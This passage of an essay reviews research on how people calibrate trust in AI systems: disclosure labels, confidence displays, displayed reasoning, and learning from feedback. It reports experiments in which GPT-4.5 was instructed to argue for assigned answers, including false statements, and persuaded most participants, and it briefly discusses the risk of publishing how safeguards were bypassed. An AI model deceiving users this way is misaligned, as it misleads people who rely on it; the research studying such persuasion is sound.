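One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The internal empathy score was negative in every exchange, so his rating counts as a very large error in the study. If the replies were kind, he may have been right about the behaviour that mattered to him. The experiment shows that ordinary users can make some use of a new cue, but the cue's relevance still needs an independent test, such as asking other people to rate the replies.

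The method also requires access to a model's activations, so when a company keeps its model private, users cannot build such a display without the company's help.

### The case against more disclosure

Disclosure costs developers time and money. ONC's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* estimated that the proposed changes would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of work in the first year, an average of up to 4,000 hours each. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $108.1 million a year from the final rule. If those savings continued forever, they would be worth about $1.5 billion today at a 7% discount rate (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544 million). These figures cover all the changes in the rule, so they do not isolate the cost of the label.

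Abolishing a label also shifts some of the work to buyers. The California letter points out that federal law still requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age and similar characteristics. If a developer spends 200 hours on a label and 100 hospitals would otherwise each need five hours to get the same answers, the label saves 300 hours. The saving disappears if only a few hospitals use the product, which is a good argument for exempting small developers from some requirements.

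Developers can also reasonably object that publishing training data or details of a model's design would reveal secrets that could help a competitor copy it. This is a poor reason to withhold results, however. Knowing that the melanoma program is 80% accurate on dark skin doesn't help a competitor build a similar one, although the competitor may use the figure to win some of the developer's customers. If evidence has to stay confidential, a developer can let an outside assessor see it.

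The risk of misuse is harder to deal with. A system card that described exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same. The developer can publish how often the attacks succeeded and leave out the method, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test and have to trust the figure.

More information can make people's judgements worse. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people weighed cues less well in tasks with more than three of them. If people are equally consistent in both kinds of task, extra cues improve accuracy only if they raise Re, the measure of how much the cues reveal, by more than 24% (the ratio of the two averages for G, 0.88 / 0.71, is about 1.24). Facts that mostly repeat what a buyer already knows are unlikely to raise Re that much. Karny and colleagues limited their display to six traits to avoid overwhelming people. A developer could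 show the three or four most relevant facts on the screen and link to the rest, provided it does not choose the facts that flatter its product.

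## Uptake: noticing, understanding and weighing information

A clinic can misjudge a program even when the developer has published all the information the clinic needs. The clinic still has to notice the information (detection) and then interpret and weigh it correctly (utilization).

Suppose the melanoma program's lower accuracy on dark skin is reported only on a page behind a pale grey link. A doctor who overlooks the link fails at detection. Another doctor notices the figure "precision: 95%" but fails at utilization by concluding that the program is right 95% of the time. Precision is the share of the program's melanoma warnings that are correct. If the test used 100 melanomas and 100 harmless moles, and the program gave 40 warnings of which 38 were correct, its precision would be 95%, but it would have missed 62 melanomas and its overall accuracy would be 68%.

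A bolder link would help the first doctor but not the second, who needs an explanation of the term. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review, associates relevance and availability with the system, and detection and utilization with the trustor. That division is too neat, because the developer chose the colour of the link and printed the word "precision" without defining it. Still, the same report can be clear to one reader and useless to another:

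| What varies between trustors | How it can spoil detection | How it can spoil utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A doctor watching her patient misses a warning on the screen | She sees a number but not what it measures |
| Time pressure | She never opens the manual | She relies on a quick sign of quality, such as the brand |
| Skill | She does not know that results by skin colour are worth looking for | She confuses precision with accuracy |
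| Prior attitudes | She likes the program and does not look for its faults | She dismisses its errors as bad luck |

### Finding errors in written reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested what people notice when they read a model's reasoning. GPT-5 solved the same problems in six formats, and 50 people recruited in university classes judged all six. In one task, participants picked the step where the reasoning changed approach. Two of the formats make this change explicit, one by stating a plan before carrying it out and the other by stating a general template before applying it, but only 60% and 64% of responses identified a change. Lim and colleagues treat the rest as failures to notice, but a participant could reasonably think that carrying out a plan is not a change of approach.

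Their second task is easier to interpret, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Three of the formats show the pattern:

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the step with the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

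Each format received at most 50 judgements in this task, so a few people's answers account for the differences in the last column. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who relied on these participants' preferences would have chosen a format in which they missed more than 40% of the errors.

### People's confidence compared with the model's

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce, which gives it a kind of confidence that users do not normally see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this confidence with the confidence of people who read the model's answers. They used three models that are now old, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and GPT-4o answering short-answer trivia questions.

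For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

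The researchers measured calibration by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group they took the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 40 answers, and 60% of them are right. She is 60% confident in each of another 60 answers, and 50% of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.

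They measured discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
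| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although each model's own probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right. This discrimination gap was about the same for all three models, but the calibration gap was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o.

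Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew the first figure and applied it to every question would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions cannot explain the results for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and it does not affect the finding about discrimination.

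Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than other participants at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, their discrimination was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, whatever their internal confidence. They also varied whether the response included a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer and how sure the model was. The typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and the typical short one had 34.

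People's confidence rose with each step in wording from "not sure" to "sure", so they noticed the wording and understood it. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, but the extra text did not help them pick out the wrong answers. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Length was unrelated to accuracy here because the researchers had set it by instruction.

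The figures for "matched wording" in the table are from a simulation. The researchers kept only the responses from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to a probability of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. They chose these cut-offs because they worked well on the same data, so the improvement looks larger than it would be with new participants. But the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations, with a discrimination of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20 for GPT-3.5. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to "I am not sure".

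Participants' improved judgement of the model's answers did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Matched wording helped them recognize a doubtful answer, but it did not give them a better one. Recognizing doubt is more useful to someone who can investigate further, such as a doctor who can order a biopsy.

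### Can newer models say how sure they are?

Wording that matches a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews attempts to use confidence to separate models' right answers from their wrong ones, and finds that discrimination on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were already in that range. At 0.80, a wrong answer would still get more confidence than a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. A model could instead decline to answer when its confidence is low, but in one of the review's examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

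Most users see only the confidence that a model states in words or percentages. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored them by the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.25 if it stated 50%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Users who switch to a more accurate model therefore cannot assume that its stated confidence is more reliable.

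### What readers take from displayed reasoning

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people answers to factual questions, together with a model's reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error, and it ended with a confident sentence, a hesitant one or neither. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the last sentence was confident, 84% when it was hesitant and 91% when the reasoning had no such sentence. They accepted 94% when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed, so one sentence about the model's certainty affected acceptance at least as much as an error in the reasoning.

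It is less clear that this did any harm. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still correctly answers no. If the other questions were similar, people were right to ignore the error and accept the answer, and the hesitant sentence made some people reject correct answers. The experiment shows that people respond to expressions of certainty, but not how often a confident tone would make them accept a false answer.

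Sun and colleagues also compared reasoning that appeared at once, after a delay or when the user clicked a button, and found no significant difference. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include false answers. They gave people with a high-school education difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and paid a bonus for judging correctly whether the AI's answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation:

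| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer improve their ability to tell right from wrong. But their figures suggest that the full reasoning helped too. People who saw it accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 21 percentage points with the full reasoning, the same as with arguments for and against,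 compared with 6 points with no explanation. Their conclusion better fits the results for showing only the argument for the answer, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

None of these differences is reliable, because each group made only about 200 judgements. A score near 60% therefore has a standard error of at least 3.5 points, and the best and worst groups are less than 7 points apart. The group given the full reasoning found it unhelpful in 43.5% of cases, compared with 17% for people who read an argument for the answer. As in Lim and colleagues' experiment, people's preferences were a poor indicator of what helped them.

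A larger experiment gives more reason to doubt summaries, which many companies now show their users. In Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues' *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), 559 people solved ten problems of the kind used in American law school admissions tests. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw its full reasoning before the answer, and some saw a summary beside the answer. Summaries increased trust, but people who saw them performed only as well as those who saw just the answer.

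Seeing an AI's reasoning may also lead people to use less of their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment with 752 people, who made hiring decisions after seeing no AI reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. The original reasoning was too long to read, so for the extensive version a model had rewritten it as three reasons for the decision, worded as if the decision had not yet been made.

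Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Knowing (not) to know* found that explanations can bring people's confidence in their own ability closer to their actual performance, which improved their decisions about when to hand a task to the AI. This happened only when the explanation revealed that the AI's logic differed from the person's own. It worked by making people less confident, possibly including those who were already performing well.

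### When an explanation identifies the weaker answer

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested explanations that nearly revealed which of two answers was better. They wrote pairs of answers to 30 questions, with one answer based on good sources and the other on poor sources or none. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with truthful explanations and chose again. The explanations might link each claim in the better answer to a source and state that nobody could check the claims in the other.

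Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. The remaining comparisons include those in which participants said they trusted both answers equally. Even after reading that one answer had no traceable source or left out important points, participants did not prefer the other in 45% of comparisons.

Their comments suggest why. Some preferred an answer that was clearer or gave practical advice. Others were confident in their own knowledge and dismissed or overlooked the explanation. Some thought a matter of taste, such as which Marvel film is best, didn't need sources. That last reason is sensible, so part of the 45% reflects a different standard rather than poor utilization.

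Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Being asked to choose twice between the same two answers may also have made participants think the researchers expected them to change their minds. Most importantly, the explanations were always true. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant, and trust typically fell only when someone checked the references.

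### Warning people about a system's limits

The largest of these tests of uptake in medicine used a program much like the melanoma example. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 2026) recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom, matched to the population by sex, age and region. Each person judged 15 of the program's predictions about skin lesions. For every lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction.

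Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second had two confident predictions, the third had two unconfident ones and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, plus a warning that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly alter the prediction. The researchers paired each introduction with each of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the program did.

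After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, all from 0 to 100. The researchers defined calibration as the distance between these ratings and the program's performance, which they measured in six ways.

People who received the warning gave a higher average trust rating (73) than those who saw no examples (67), so it did not make them more cautious. Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration from case to case. "Reliably" overstates the result, because the two groups' calibration differed on only three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Whether the higher trust rating is an improvement also depends on the measure, since it is closer to the accuracy of a program that is right 80% of the time but further from that of one that is right 60%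 of the time.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the group with the warning had also seen two examples, so the warning or the examples could have caused the difference. The better comparison is with the group that saw one confident and one unconfident example and no warning, and those two groups did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore does not show that the warning itself had any effect. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference.

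Ventura and colleagues also report that the cases people saw mattered much more than what the introduction told them. The case sets explained 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust and 33% for estimated accuracy, while the introductions explained about 3% of each. But calibration depends on the program's performance as well as on a person's ratings, and performance differed between the sets. Someone who ignores the cases and gives every prediction a 70 is perfectly calibrated if the program is right in 70% of her cases, and 20 points out if it is right in 90%. The sets explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings, and the introductions a further 5%. Participants also never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little chance to discover how well the program performed on their set.

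People who were generally more inclined to trust AI also gave higher ratings. Each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust AI was associated with about 9 more points out of 100 on a trust questionnaire at the end, but only about 3 more on the ratings of individual cases.

Participants hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy in their ratings. Trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, and each correlated with estimated accuracy at about 0.9. Perhaps most people do not separate these ideas, or perhaps they tend to give the same answer on three similar sliders placed next to each other. Either way, asking people to rate both accuracy and trust after every case will not show whether they think a system is accurate but still do not trust it.

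### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which methods of this kind reduced overreliance. A dermatologist who writes down her own diagnosis will at least notice when the program disagrees with her. If this takes an extra minute per patient, it adds 40 minutes to a day with 40 patients.

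It may also lead people to reject good advice in favour of their own first answer, a real danger for novices. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments usually did worse when they overruled the model. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which several remedies made people rely less on wrong advice from a language model but did not make their reliance more appropriate overall.

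Another approach is to make answers easier to check. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. Checking is worthwhile if:

k < p × d × L

Here k is the time, money or effort that checking takes, p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, and L is the loss from an unnoticed error. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot about a court ruling. An unnoticed mistake would waste an hour of her time. Reading the ruling takes five minutes and would certainly reveal the mistake, so she should check if she thinks the chance of error is above 8.3%. If the chatbot links to the exact paragraph and checking takes one minute, the threshold falls to 1.7%.

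People have to estimate p themselves, and they often set it too low. A lawyer who puts the chance of error at 5% when it is really 10% will skip the five-minute check she ought to make, but she will still make the one-minute check. Easy checking therefore protects people who trust a system too much, as long as they do check. Palod and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The developer has to make sure each link supports the claim beside it, or the links will raise trust without justifying it.

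Arguments for and against an answer take time to read, and a model can write a plausible objection to a correct answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the supporting argument, but they also accepted fewer right ones. Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence has a similar drawback, since hesitant wording will discourage some people from accepting correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues also had to query the model twice to match the wording, once for its confidence and once for the explanation.

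Training people on a system's errors could help with both detection and utilization by showing them which warning signs to look for and what the signs mean. The introductions in Ventura and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence against this, because they included only two examples, and those showed unconfident predictions, not necessarily wrong ones. A longer course would take staff away from their work and could easily make errors seem more common than they are. If a program is wrong in 5% of cases and half of the training examples are errors, doctors may conclude that it fails far more often than it does. Trainers can state the real error rate alongside the examples, but they will have to replace the examples whenever an update changes which cases the program gets wrong.

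## What people learn from using a system

A doctor with no training on a program's errors might still discover them by using it. In a year of daily use, she will see far more of the melanoma program's behaviour than a label or a short course could show her, so we might expect her to correct a wrong first impression.

This can happen only if she sees enough cases and the program stays the same while she learns. She also needs prompt, clear ground-truth feedback, which means learning from an independent source whether each answer was right.

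A user may need to see more cases than she expects before she can judge how often a program is wrong. A program that is wrong in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in its first 20 (0.95²⁰), and one that is wrong in 10% of cases has a 12% chance (0.90²⁰). Twenty correct answers are therefore weak evidence about which of the two she is using.

Her feedback may also be one-sided. If the program calls a mole suspicious, she removes it and a laboratory reports whether it was cancer. If the program calls a mole harmless and she agrees, nobody tests it. She learns about false alarms but not missed cancers. Repetition without feedback may not help. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' experiment, who never learned which predictions were right, did not improve over 15 cases.

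### Learning under good conditions

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people nearly ideal feedback. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. The participant judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder did not help, and the confidence was the only clue. The researchers made half the answers "right" and varied how confidence was related to them:

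| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's own estimate that the answer is right, then:

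log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to the AI's confidence. After each round, b changes according to how wrong her estimate was:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is her learning rate. A similar rule changes w.

People with the overconfident AI started with an average b of 0.62, so they took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. Their learning rate after a wrong answer was 0.46, so one wrong answer at that confidence would lower b to 0.32 and their estimate to 58%. By the last round, b was −1.9 and their estimate was 13%. The true figure was close to zero, so they had corrected most of their initial overestimate. People who never find out g cannot make this correction.

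Even with perfect feedback, 44% of the people with the reversed AI were right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The task was also easier than judging a real chatbot. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which no language model's confidence does on realistic factual questions. Half the answers were wrong, so participants had about 25 errors to learn from, whereas a program that is right 95% of the time would have given them two or three.

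### Reactions to errors

Feedback can also lead people to judge a system too harshly. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it outperformed human forecasters. This is the classic evidence for algorithm aversion. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) similarly found that when people followed an AI and did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less in the next case and their own predictions got worse, although the AI was better than they were on average.

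Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in 2019 that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many cases each figure is based on and how similar those cases are. Suppose a system judged 360 of 400 skin photographs correctly in its developer's test, and a doctor then sees it get only 14 of her first 20 cases right. If her patients are like those in the test, she should pool the results, which gives 374 out of 420, or 89%, one point below the developer's figure. But if the test photographs showed mostly light skin and her patients mostly have dark skin, her 20 cases may be the better guide.

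Many researchers have suspected that early errors reduce trust more than late ones. If a system stays the same, the order should not matter, because the same number of errors is the same evidence in any order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right 47.5% of the time. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. The order strongly affected people who had studied entomology. Those who saw the errors first trusted the classifier less throughout, and one wrote that it improved but that its early mistakes were "too scandalous". Novices overestimated its accuracy in either order, probably because they could not recognize the errors.

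That experiment used a run of 21 errors. The evidence about single mistakes is mixed. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases with an algorithm's advice. Their reported trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered, but they relied on the advice significantly less only after early ones. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern. Its 364 participants saw 14 images each, with at most one error, and trust was lowest when the error came last, especially if it was a severe error in a military scenario. But Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the final image, so trust had no chance to recover from an error on that image. Kahr and colleagues' results suggest that it might have recovered after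 a few more correct answers.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In those experiments, people's reactions depended on knowing that an error had occurred, which chatbot users often don't know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared what people learn about an adviser with and without feedback.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. One question was whether a full bath overflows when a block of ice floating in it melts. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. It was told which answer to argue for and was allowed to make false statements.

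The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded the participant.

Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation in Experiment 1, but not in Experiment 2. In both experiments, the fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. In Experiment 3, participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback. Their fifth question was one they had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser was arguing for a false answer.

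| Persuaded in the fifth conversation | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a perfect record much more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could be due to chance.

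In Experiment 1, 61% of people sided with an adviser even after feedback showed that it had just been wrong all four times. Some of them were probably close to guessing, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance.

The 67% in Experiment 3 gave up a correct answer for a false one. They had some reason to, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong, and these participants had just seen the adviser be right four times in a row. Their trust was arguably justified but inaccurate. Feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to a rare error by one that was usually right.

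Participants without feedback could still tell bad arguments from good ones to some extent. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them in 53% of disagreements, and the one that was always right persuaded them in 83%. Yet by the fifth conversation, they had not come to distrust the adviser that was always wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable unless someone confirms it.

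Even people who knew that an adviser was unreliable could not tell why. After Experiment 1, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated two explanations for its false statements on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.7 to accidental error and 5.9 to instructions to mislead, which was the true explanation. The cause matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes on hard questions may still be safe on easy ones, whereas one instructed to mislead could be accurate on every question except those where its controller gains from a false answer.

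Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 90% of people if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers, 51% and 45%, did not differ significantly.

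This need not be a prejudice in favour of machines, because many human advisers explained correct answers badly. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for the model. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Learning that an adviser was right is weaker evidence of their knowledge if they explained the answer badly than if they explained it well.

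Participants in all four experiments tended to trust the model from the first conversation. A good record did little to increase their trust, and most changes in reliance were decreases after feedback revealed errors. If this is typical, users who get no feedback will keep roughly the trust they started with.

### How far the results extend

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, and they earned nothing for correct answers. GPT-4.5 is now retired, and ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend an assigned answer. Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the finding about what happens without feedback has not been replicated with GPT-5 or with older participants.

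The most important limit may be how little participants knew. The researchers chose hard questions, and initial answers were right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They also arranged that each participant had been wrong on two of the first four questions and that the adviser disagreed on two. Participants therefore could not judge the adviser by how often they agreed with it. A doctor who is right 90% of the time, by contrast, would find that an always-wrong program contradicted her in nine cases out of ten. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, partly from how confidently the advisers agreed with them.

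The results are therefore most relevant to people who ask an AI about things they don't know, which is a common reason to use one. Experts, like the entomologists, can partly rely on their own knowledge in place of feedback.

### When the advice gets worse

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether people notice when an AI's advice gets worse. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90%. The researchers mention feedback only for practice rounds, so participants apparently had to spot the bad advice themselves.

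People reported less trust and more distrust, but only after the accuracy of the advice had dropped below 75%. (The paper's abstract says that trust increased, apparently by mistake. Its results and conclusion describe a fall, as does Peters in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*.) When the advice improved again, trust stayed low, but people used the advice as much as before.

These participants could do the task moderately well without help. That may be why they noticed the decline, whereas the students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment did not react to a bad adviser. These participants still accepted 45% of the wrong advice overall, compared with 86% of the right advice.

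Half of the participants in Peters and Scharlau's study were told to remain sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The study measured performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as a person gets better at telling two categories apart. Correct advice raised d′ by 1.5 in the neutral group and by 1.4 in the sceptical group. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.68 in the neutral group and by 0.64 in the sceptical group. The instruction slightly reduced the benefit people got from good advice and did not clearly protect them from bad advice.

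Peters and Scharlau say that the instruction tended to worsen performance, but the overall difference was tiny, and the sceptical group did better in one of their four experiments. The neutral group also knew that the AI could make mistakes, so the two instructions may have been too similar to have much effect. The safer conclusion is that a general warning at the start did not help. Many chatbots show a similar general warning, a small notice that answers may contain errors, but it stays on the screen and so could work differently.

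Specific warnings look more promising than general ones because they tell users when to be careful. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes an experiment that taught people a language model's particular patterns of failure. They became better at predicting its errors in 10 academic subjects and worse in 4. The lessons had named almost all of the 10 subjects in which people improved. In the other 4, people seem to have applied the descriptions of failures to questions that did not fit them.

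### Which everyday uses supply feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life may come late, as with financial or dietary advice, or depend on many other causes, as with a job application. For questions about history or personal relationships it may never come. Some common uses compare as follows:

| Use of a chatbot | What the user finds out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
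| Writing code | Whether it runs and passes its tests, often within seconds | Security holes, and errors on inputs that nobody tried |
| Treating a rash | Whether it clears up, after days or weeks | Whether it would have cleared up anyway |
| Deciding whether to change jobs | How the new job turns out, after months or years | How the old one would have turned out |
| Asking about a historical event | Usually nothing | Whether the answer was true |

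Coding is the best case for learning from use. A programmer gets fast and fairly clear feedback many times a day, so she can learn which tasks a model handles well, at least until its developer changes it. But code that runs can still do the wrong thing. If she never tests for security holes, she may learn that the model writes working code and wrongly assume the code is also secure.

It is hard to learn from experience whether a system gives good advice about life. A person who leaves her job on a chatbot's recommendation and is happy a year later may credit the chatbot, although she might have been happier if she had stayed. If she is unhappy, she may blame her new manager. She will not make the same decision many times, and she cannot see how her life would have gone if she had chosen differently.

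A programmer who has watched a chatbot write hundreds of working functions may start to trust its advice about life as well. Feedback could have corrected her trust in its code, but she may never find out if its life advice is wrong.

Users can sometimes create the feedback they lack. Someone can ask a chatbot questions in her own field, where she knows the answers, although it may do better or worse in other fields. A clinic can re-examine a random sample of the moles that the program classified as harmless. If 1% of those moles were cancers, though, the clinic would have to re-examine about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

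## Judgements passed on by others: labels, certificates and reviews

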